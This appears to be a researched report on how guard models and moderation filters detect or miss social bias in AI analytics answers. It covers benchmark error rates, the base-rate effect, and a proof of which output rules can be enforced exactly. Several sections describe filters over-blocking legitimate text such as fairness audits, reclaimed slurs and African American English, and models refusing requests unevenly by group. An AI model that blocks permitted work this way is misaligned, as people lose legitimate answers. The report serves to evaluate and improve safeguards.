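Suppose a filter flags 50 texts, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 biased ones. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 62 on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama Guard 3's F1 varied enormously with the type of text. The table compares it with DeBERTa-v2-XL, a classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on part of the collection:

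| Dataset | Content | Llama Guard 3 | DeBERTa-v2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hateful and toxic posts | 90 | 91 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic statements written by AI | 84 | 83 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 50 | 97 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 77 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes in answers to questions | 17 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Links between gender and occupation | 0 | 100 |

Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 50 on the CrowS-Pairs part of the collection. Every sentence in that part is biased, so every flag is correct, and the score means that the model caught about a third of the sentences. The claim that foreign-born employees "tend to be less committed" is much more like these sentences than like the posts in HateXplain.

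Some of the low scores reflect a difference in policy. Meta trained Llama Guard to detect text that demeans or dehumanises people, and a sentence that gives a woman a typically female occupation does neither. A filter that flagged every report about a female nurse would be useless to a hospital. The low scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are harder to justify, because many companies would want to block the sentences in those datasets.

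The overall results show what a company would trade by choosing a different kind of filter:

| Detector | False negatives | False positives | F1 | Median time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 35.9% | 18.6% | 75 | 371 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a general model | 2.1% | 74.6% | 87 | 378 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a general model | 4.6% | 55.7% | 89 | 591 ms |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 5.0% | 32.8% | 92 | 13 ms |
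| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 4.7% | 22.5% | 94 | 102 ms |

The first three models received a written policy and ten labelled examples with each text. The general models missed very few biased texts, but they also flagged more than half of the legitimate ones. The F1 score partly hides this problem, because in a collection where 70% of the texts are biased, a filter that flagged everything would score 82. That is higher than the score of Llama Guard 3, which wrongly flagged the fewest legitimate texts of the five models.

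The fine-tuned classifiers did best overall, and the smaller one was almost 30 times as fast as Llama Guard 3. Their better results probably come partly from having trained on other texts in the same twelve datasets used for the test, although Majumdar and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the test. A company would need its own labelled examples to get a similar benefit.

The small classifiers did worse on texts that target several groups, such as a claim that foreign-born women are unreliable. RoBERTa-large, another fine-tuned classifier, had a false-negative rate up to 37 percentage points higher for texts that targeted both gender and race than for texts that targeted only one of them. The gap was 44 points for gender and sexual orientation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gaps were only 9 and 16 points. These rates seem to measure whether a model named the right groups, so a classifier may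 still have recognised some of the texts as biased.

Bias against nationalities was among the hardest to detect for every type of model, so filters may miss it when a company asks about foreign-born staff.

### Have newer guard models closed the gap?

Llama Guard 3 was released in 2024, and some of its successors and competitors include bias as an explicit category. No published study appears to have tested Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian 4.1 or gpt-oss-safeguard on a collection as broad as the one by Majumdar and colleagues.

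The closest comparison comes from *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which examines whether compressing a model makes it more or less biased. The study used Llama Guard 3 to label answers before and after compression, and a graduate student checked 400 of them by hand. Llama Guard 3 was right 88% of the time when it found no change, but on two of the datasets it reported so many false changes that the true number may be half the number reported. Qwen3Guard's positive results were more often right, but neither model was better on every measure.

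*CoBia* (2025), a study of bias in conversations, describes Granite Guardian as having higher recall but lower precision than Llama Guard and ShieldGemma (Google's guard model). This description concerns the 2024 version and doesn't include separate results for social bias.

The gap has probably narrowed a little, at least in how often a flag is correct. But there is far too little evidence to assume that a newer guard model reliably catches polite stereotypes.

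### Bias that emerges during a conversation

The texts in these collections stand alone, but a manager may ask several questions in a row. Hida and colleagues tested six language models in conversations about 240 stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and wrote each question in response to the last answer. It had instructions to avoid slurs, explicit stereotypes and attempts to trick the model. Between 9% and 26% of the conversations contained at least one biased reply within five turns, depending on the model and on how indirect the questions were.

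The researchers applied ShieldGemma to the finished conversations. If a question or reply scored at least 0.5, they treated that turn and everything after it as blocked. This strict rule stopped most conversations from an older benchmark, in which the user openly pushes the model towards bias. It stopped far fewer of the natural conversations, and some of those it let through contained biased replies. Replies in the natural conversations scored, on average, between 0.05 and 0.10.

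One of the published conversations shows how mild such bias can be. The user asks whether it is a valid concern that children are more trouble than they're worth, and the model says it is. GPT-4o-mini, which also acted as judge, labelled this reply as biased, as did most of the human annotators, though many readers would disagree. In a sample of 125 replies, the judge's verdict matched the human majority 79% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31. A company might therefore be happy to show some of the replies that ShieldGemma "missed".

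Short tests also miss some biased replies. When Hida and colleagues extended the conversations to ten turns, the first biased reply came after the fifth turn in another 8% to 11% of them.

### Should a filter have flagged these puzzles?

Guard models at first appeared to do even worse in an experiment with logic puzzles. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025) asked language models to work out from clues, for example, which person is the nurse and which is the doctor. Each puzzle had three versions with the same logical structure. The solution matched gender stereotypes in one version (Alice is the nurse) and reversed them in another (Alice is the doctor). The third, neutral version used labels such as "Person A" instead of names.

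Llama 3.1 70B completely solved 54% of the smallest puzzles when the solution matched the stereotype, 49% when the labels were neutral and 38% when the solution reversed the stereotype. The other models' scores followed the same order. On larger puzzles, the models' mistakes also tended to match stereotypes.

Jahara and colleagues then sent the larger puzzles, with Llama's solutions, to Llama Guard 4 and asked it to look for implicit bias. There were 504 puzzles of each size and version. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the neutral puzzles and at most two in any other set. All the flagged puzzles concerned health conditions. It classified them as defamation, a category for false claims about real people, although everyone in the puzzles is invented. The researchers conclude that current guardrails miss implicit bias.

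That conclusion fairly describes the outcome, but there was no good reason for a filter to act on most of these puzzles. "Alice is the nurse" is the correct solution when the clues make Alice the nurse, and a filter that blocked it would reject a right answer for matching a stereotype. If the clues make her the doctor, the same sentence is wrong, but a filter could detect the error only by solving the puzzle. Even then, one wrong solution could be an ordinary mistake. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared hundreds of puzzles across versions.

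The exception would be a model that stated a stereotype as its reason, such as that Alice must be the nurse because she is a woman. In some runs Llama Guard 4 also received the model's written reasoning, and a sentence like that would deserve a flag. But in the published examples of faulty reasoning, the mistakes look like errors of logic, such as a misread clue.

An analytics assistant that matches employees to vacancies could behave the same way. Each recommendation might look reasonable, even if the assistant recommends qualified women slightly less often than qualified men. A company would be more likely to discover this by rerunning the same cases with men's and women's names swapped than by filtering the recommendations one at a time.

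### Legitimate text that filters block

Researchers have studied mistaken blocking less than missed hatred, but the results so far are just as troubling. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The table gives their results for two datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments contains longer comments with open abuse, and SBIC focuses on implied hatred and stereotypes.

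| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | Civil Comments: false negatives | SBIC: false positives | SBIC: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

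Every service missed more of the implied hatred than of the open abuse. Google's service had a low miss rate on Civil Comments because it flagged comments too readily, including more than half of the harmless ones. In another dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless texts.

Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names in neutral sentences and calculated how much each word contributed to the scores from filtering services. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hatred. They were too strict with texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and with counter-speech, which often repeats the hatred it argues against. A sentence such as "Attrition among Black employees fell from 14% to 11%" contains the kind of word that raised these scores.

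Some errors come from thresholds rather than the classifiers. On ToxiGen, Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. It still missed 75% of the hateful texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of the harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. The services may also have changed since 2024, and Amazon and Microsoft now sell other filters for the output of language models.

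#### Slurs, quotations and dialect

People sometimes use a slur for their own group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested separate filters and general models on 300 posts that contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the community targeted by the slur had judged each post, and by majority vote they classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses.

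WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and nearly every hostile one, so its verdict indicated little more than the presence of a slur. AllenAI designed it to check requests to language models and their replies, not posts like these. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of two of the slurs at high rates, and it mostly put friendly and hostile posts in the same category of harm.

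A clearer policy helped only to a limited extent. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is not a violation, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this gain to the general drop in scores, since ShieldGemma had flagged too much before, and warn that it could now miss more real abuse.

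*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the study behind the collection of posts, describes such errors as part of a wider pattern called identity-term bias, in which slurs and group names make text more likely to be labeled hateful whatever the context. A filter with this bias could easily flag the retailer's summary of delivery reviews for the slur it quotes, and the quotation marks would probably make little difference.

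Filters can also block harmless text because of its dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier findings that systems for detecting harmful content disproportionately flag African American English because of its grammar and word choice rather than what the writer means. If an assistant quotes customer comments word for word in a summary, the filter might remove a larger share of comments from Black customers than from others. The summary would then underreport their complaints without its readers knowing.

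Haq and Saldías studied refusals by the model itself rather than by a separate filter. When a prompt stated that the user was Black, two models refused more often. When a request for help was worded in African American English without stating the user's race, refusals fell almost to zero. The dialect wording was synthetic and fairly exaggerated, so real speakers might get different results.

#### Fairness audits

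No published test appears to measure how often filters block fairness audits. The legitimate texts in the collection by Majumdar and colleagues are a partial substitute, since many of them name groups without attacking them. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 18.6% of these texts, and the general models with a written policy flagged between 55% and 78%. An audit of promotion rates is drier than most of these texts and should be easier to recognise as harmless. But it names a group in almost every sentence, and a single flag might be enough to withhold the whole report.

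### Refusals that differ by group

A model can also decline a request before an output filter has any answer to check. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 requests for harmful text from the WildGuardMix dataset. They inserted each of 41 groups into every request, such as one for an essay arguing that the group should not hold important jobs, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

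These models refused more requests about Mexicans, Jews, Muslims and transgender people, and fewer about Americans, Canadians, French people and Taoists, whereas a fair model would refuse equally often for every group. The differences were statistically significant for every combination of model and attribute except GPT-4o and gender. A user who asked for insulting text was therefore more likely to get it about the French than about Mexicans.

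The experiment mainly tests how developers trained the models. Only a second run of Gemini included a separate safety filter, set to block content that was very likely to be unsafe. The same nationalities were among the most refused with the filter on and off, which suggests that the filter alone did not cause the unevenness. Since every request was malicious, the results don't show how often a model would refuse an ordinary question about Mexican employees. If it did refuse, the output filter would usually pass the refusal as harmless text, and the company's log would contain no sign of a problem.

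### When biased answers are rare

Benchmarks contain far more biased text than a company's reports do, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose an analytics assistant writes 100,000 answers, of which 100 are biased, and the filter has the error rates that Majumdar and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3, namely 0.359 for false negatives and 0.186 for false positives:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
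|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Legitimate answers | 18,581 | 81,319 | 99,900 |
| Total | 18,645 | 81,355 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in 290 is correct. If *p* is the share of answers that are biased, *m* the false-negative rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

With *p* at 70%, as in the benchmark, the formula gives 89%. With *p* at 0.1%, it gives 0.34% for the same filter.

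If the company blocks flagged answers, almost one question in five loses its explanation. Among the answers that managers still receive, the share that are biased falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,300. If a person checks every flag instead, at 30 seconds each, the work takes 155 hours.

A classifier with fewer misses would still flag mostly legitimate answers. With DeBERTa-v2-XL's error rates, the filter would catch 95 of the biased answers but also flag about 22,500 legitimate ones. For half of Llama Guard 3's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 18.6% to 0.06%.

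### Why a company's own rates will differ

The number of false positives would probably be much lower than 18,581. Bias benchmarks deliberately use difficult legitimate texts, many of which name a group or contain crude language, while most business answers concern orders, costs and delivery times. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 answers, including the 100 biased ones, name a demographic group. If the filter wrongly flags 18.6% of the legitimate answers among these 5,000 and 0.1% of all other answers, it will flag about 1,000 legitimate answers, and 6% of its flags will be correct.

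That number is more manageable, but about nine in ten of the false positives would be answers about demographic groups. The filter would often wrongly block answers for people who audit pay and promotion, but rarely for managers asking about delivery times.

The real false-negative rate could easily be higher than 35.9%. The benchmark includes many openly hateful posts, which Llama Guard 3 recognises well, but a business assistant is more likely to produce a polite stereotype. If 90% of the model's flags on StereoSet were correct, its F1 of 36 there would mean it caught only 22% of the stereotypes. Business answers can also be biased because they contradict the company's figures, and none of these text collections tests for that. Majumdar and colleagues add that their texts are all in English and come mostly from the Global North.

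### How a company can measure its own filter

False positives are easier to measure than misses. A company can run the filter on recent answers without blocking anything, draw 1,000 legitimate answers at random and count how many were flagged. If the filter flagged 20, the false-positive rate is about 2%, give or take 0.9 percentage points. The company should also measure the rate separately for fairness audits, quoted customer comments and comments in dialect, since a random sample will contain few of these.

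The method Hartmann and colleagues used for group names is easy to copy. A tester writes a harmless sentence, such as "Attrition among Polish employees fell from 14% to 11%", and runs it through the filter 20 times, naming a different group each time. If the filter flags some versions and passes others, the group name must be the cause.

Misses are harder to measure because they are rare. A random sample of 1,000 passed answers from the first example would contain fewer than 0.5 biased answers on average. Sampling the risky answers more heavily and then scaling up the results is more efficient. Suppose the filter passed 80,000 answers, of which 4,000 name a group. Reviewers read 1,000 of those 4,000 and find 8 biased ones, which suggests about 32 in all 4,000. They also read 500 of the other 76,000 and find none. When a sample of *n* answers contains no biased ones, the true rate could still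 be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (with 95% confidence). Here that is 0.6%, so up to about 456 of the 76,000 answers might be biased, including replies that agree with a manager's prejudice without naming any group.

Staff could get a more precise figure by taking 200 real answers, adding an unsupported claim about a group to each and counting how many the filter catches. If it catches 64%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. The test covers only the kinds of bias that its writers thought of, so it helps to include polite stereotypes, flattering ones and claims about two groups at once. Running the filter on the 200 original answers too shows whether it reacts to the added claim or only to the subject.

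To decide which answers are biased, at least two people should label each answer independently, with the question and the figures in front of them. Ideally, they would include members of the groups concerned. If the reviewers disagree on a fifth of the answers, as the judge and the human majority did in the study by Hida and colleagues, a difference of two or three percentage points between two filters is not a good reason to prefer one.

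## Which output rules can be enforced without error

Future filters will probably miss fewer stereotypes than Llama Guard 3 did. Some rules can be enforced without error, but for others, every filter will sometimes miss a forbidden answer or block a legitimate one. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove which rules belong to each group for a model that can write any text.

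### The theorem and its proof

In the proof, a rule is the set of texts it forbids. A rule is decidable if some algorithm, however slow, always finishes and correctly determines whether the rule forbids any given text. The rule "No answer may contain the word 'worthless'" is decidable because a program can read an answer from start to end and report whether the word appeared.

Amer and colleagues call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy, because a filter can block everything or pass everything. They prove that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

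Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the rule can itself serve as the filter. For the other half, suppose that a company already has an exact filter, which may read the prompt as well as the answer. The company could then decide the rule for any text as follows:

1. Run the model on every combination of prompt and random seed (the value that fixes the model's random choices), in a fixed order, until it writes the text. The search must end because the model can produce every text.
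2. Give the filter the text and the prompt that led to it.
3. Take the filter's verdict as the answer. The text is a possible output for that prompt, so an exact filter judges it correctly.

The search may take too long to be practical, but it always ends, which is all the definition requires. A rule therefore has an exact filter only if some algorithm can decide the rule. A larger guard model doesn't remove this limit, because it is also an algorithm. Random choices don't help either, because a randomised filter will be wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

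The second part of the theorem is that any filter for an undecidable rule is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could store those texts in a table with the correct verdicts, and the filter and table together would decide the rule, which is impossible. A filter that blocks everything forbidden can only make mistakes by blocking permitted texts, so it must block infinitely many of them.

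A rule can be clear but undecidable, such as "Never approve a program that would delete the employee table". Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is true. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. More generally, a program can run any calculation first and delete the table only if the calculation ends. A filter that always distinguished dangerous programs from safe ones could therefore be used to determine which calculations end, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that for every program.

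### Three rules for an analytics assistant

A ban on a fixed list of words can be enforced without error. According to Amer and colleagues, a simple program can check the text in one step per character and can take some context into account, such as whether one word immediately follows another. But the filter only does what the rule says, so a bad rule can still block harmless text. For example, a rule that bans certain letters wherever they occur can block the sales figures for Scunthorpe, because the town's name contains an obscene word.

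A rule that queries may use a protected column only if the user selected it can also be enforced without error, provided the software records the selection, for instance as a tick beside "country of birth". If the software had to infer from a question about fair promotions whether the manager wanted a breakdown by sex, the rule would depend on judgement again. With recorded ticks, the application can check queries mechanically and block any that uses a protected column without a tick, whether directly or through a saved view. For example, it would block a count of "unreliable" employees that filters on `born_abroad` without a tick.

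Some assistants write Python programs instead of SQL, and no filter can always determine from a program's text what the program will do. The company can instead enforce the rule while the program runs. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specific actions if and only if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. A database that refuses every request for an unticked column is such a monitor for its own data. It can't protect an exported copy of the employee table, because it doesn't observe programs that read the copy.

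The rule "no unfair statement about a group" doesn't yet specify exactly which texts break it, so the theorem doesn't apply. Hard cases have no correct verdict until someone defines the rule more precisely. This differs from an undecidable rule, where every text has a correct verdict but no algorithm can find them all.

A company could define "unfair" as whatever a particular guard model flags when it runs without randomness. The guard model would then enforce the rule without error, but only because the definition counts every decision the model makes as correct. A definition written for people to apply is more useful but open to dispute.

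### Disagreement about what is unfair

The labelling instructions used by Hida and colleagues exempt statistical information from the label "biased" if, among other conditions, it has no "unfair implication". To apply this exemption to a statement such as "attrition is higher at site A, where most staff are foreign-born", a reviewer must already know what counts as unfair.

More precise definitions are of limited help. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 people in the United States rated news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Each person received one of several definitions of each kind. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Longer explanations of the same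 definition made little difference to the ratings.

People also disagreed when they had the same definition. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.56 for political bias but only 0.11 for gender bias. They were judging whole news articles, which leave more room for interpretation than a two-sentence answer about attrition, so reviewers of business answers might agree more often.

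Language models can be even more sensitive than people to how bias is defined. Changing the definition of gender bias moved people's average rating by at most 0.34 points, but GPT-4o's by up to 0.96 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by up to 0.80. A company that rewrites one sentence of its policy may therefore change its filter's behaviour more than its reviewers would expect.

Some reasonable-sounding definitions conflict with accuracy. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, examine questions about which group has the highest or lowest rate of something, such as unemployment. One of their fairness measures rewards a model for naming all groups equally often. They prove that if a model answers a share *a* of such questions correctly and each question has two possible answers, the measure can't exceed

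−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

This limit is 1 when half the answers are correct, 0.47 when 90% are, and 0 when all are, so an assistant that always names the right group would get the worst possible score. Huang and colleagues want even-handedness in judgements about individuals, not in factual answers. A company should make the same distinction in its policy.

People also disagree over whether fairness means treating all groups alike or, as Wang and colleagues argue, sometimes recognising relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Models did better on four benchmarks when asked to identify relevant differences before deciding. A guard model could follow the same two steps, for example by considering expired work permits before it judges an explanation of why foreign-born staff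 left.

Clearer wording can reduce some of the disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) tested two methods borrowed from law, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling models how to interpret them. Both made verdicts on 5,000 scenarios more consistent. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) defends some ambiguity as deliberate, because very specific rules create loopholes while general principles can cover new cases. When a policy allows several defensible decisions, a filter's decision can differ from a reviewer's without being a mistake.

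### How much the theorem matters in practice

Real analytics assistants don't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because their answers have a maximum length. A rule can therefore forbid only finitely many answers, and in principle a table listing them all would be an exact filter. *LLM Censorship* (2023), an earlier paper with a related result, similarly acknowledges that undecidability does not technically apply to real computers.

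The table is too large to use in practice. The foreign-born answer has 149 characters, and even an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 10²¹³ texts of that length. No general algorithm can build exact filters for an undecidable rule from the length limit alone, because anyone could then decide the rule for any text by building the filter for its length and running it. But the theorem doesn't rule out a small, fast filter that enforces a particular rule on short answers.

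Time limits have a similar effect. If a company stops every program after a fixed number of steps, it can run a program in isolation up to that limit and see whether it deletes the table. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is never wrong must do nearly as much work as running the program up to the limit.

A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns how many texts a filter gets wrong, not how often those texts occur. A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts that no manager will ever read. Amer and colleagues show that the average error can be made arbitrarily small. Suppose 99% of an assistant's answers come from a finite collection that someone has correctly sorted into forbidden and permitted texts. A filter that passes only the permitted ones never lets a forbidden answer through and wrongly blocks at most 1% of all answers. Sorting the collection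 is the hard part, particularly because models rarely write the same paragraph twice.

Pérez-Acle also found that hard cases were rare among 2.2 million random programs. About 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each program's first 128 steps was enough to catch them all. Programs written to defeat a checker are much harder to judge. The same may be true of questions to an analytics assistant, so a low error rate for ordinary managers is weak evidence of how well the filter would handle an employee who deliberately tries to obtain an insulting report.

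An answer can be unfair even when the rules are enforced exactly. A perfect word filter would let through the foreign-born answer, and a perfect column filter would let through a query that uses home language as a stand-in for birthplace. Amer and colleagues add that blocking more is not necessarily safer, because someone may need the blocked text to discover a problem. For example, a rule against comparing pay by sex would be easy to enforce exactly but would hide the 11.5% gap.

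### Designing rules that a filter can meet

A company that wants an exact check can restrict what the assistant may write. Tableau Pulse's templated findings are a partial example, although a language model then rewords them. A stricter assistant would answer only in approved sentence forms:

> Attrition is [rate] at [site] and [rate] at [site]. Among [job] staff, attrition is [rate] at [site] and [rate] at [site]. With the company's overall mix of jobs, attrition would be [rate] at [site] and [rate] at [site].

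Software can match each sentence to a form and check its rates against the query results. For sites A and B, the last form would give 15% for both. The assistant could not write that foreign-born employees are less committed, because no form attributes a trait to people.

It could still mislead by using only the first form. The rule "never mislead the reader" is hard to check, but "include the rates for each type of job whenever an answer compares two sites" is easy to check. Pérez-Acle similarly recommends that rules for programs require something that visibly happens instead of forbidding something from ever happening.

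Limiting the assistant to prewritten forms makes it less flexible. If staff left because a bus route closed, the assistant cannot report it unless someone has written a form for it. Pérez-Acle measured a similar loss in very small models of programs, using a simple test that approves only programs containing no forbidden operation. The test never approved an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it approved fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three internal states to five. These percentages don't carry over to sentences, but longer and more varied answers would probably also be harder to cover with a short list of forms. A company should first list the answers the assistant must be able to give, including those for pay audits, and then write forms for them.

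For assistants that write freely, Amer and colleagues recommend stating which errors the company tolerates, how often, in what use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes. Such a rule might read:

> For managers' questions about staff figures, the filter may miss at most 5% of answers that attribute a trait to people because of a protected characteristic. It may block at most 1% of legitimate answers. The HR analytics team reviews complaints and repeats the tests whenever the model changes.

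*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether a filter's miss rate is within a set limit. The company runs the filter on labelled forbidden examples that were not used to develop it, then calculates an upper bound on the true miss rate. With 200 examples, a limit of 5% and 95% confidence, the filter may miss at most four. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would miss four or fewer less than 3% of the time. If the company tries ten versions of the filter's instructions and keeps the best, a version is more likely to pass by luck, so each may miss at most two. If none passes, the company has to improve the filter or accept a higher limit.

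Jawad and colleagues tested their method on attacks and leaks of sensitive information, not on social bias. The filter passed more legitimate requests when it was allowed more misses. The guarantee requires the examples to be a random sample of the forbidden answers the filter will meet. If a company writes its own examples, the guarantee covers only answers like those.

A company can limit false positives in the same way, but the filter will then usually miss more biased or harmful answers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) adjusted a filter that used Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful emails. The share of legitimate emails it flagged fell from 4% to 0.8%, while the share of harmful emails it missed rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. At those rates, if an analytics assistant wrote 100,000 answers, 100 of them biased, the adjusted filter would wrongly flag about 800 legitimate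 answers instead of 4,000 and miss about 12 biased ones instead of six.
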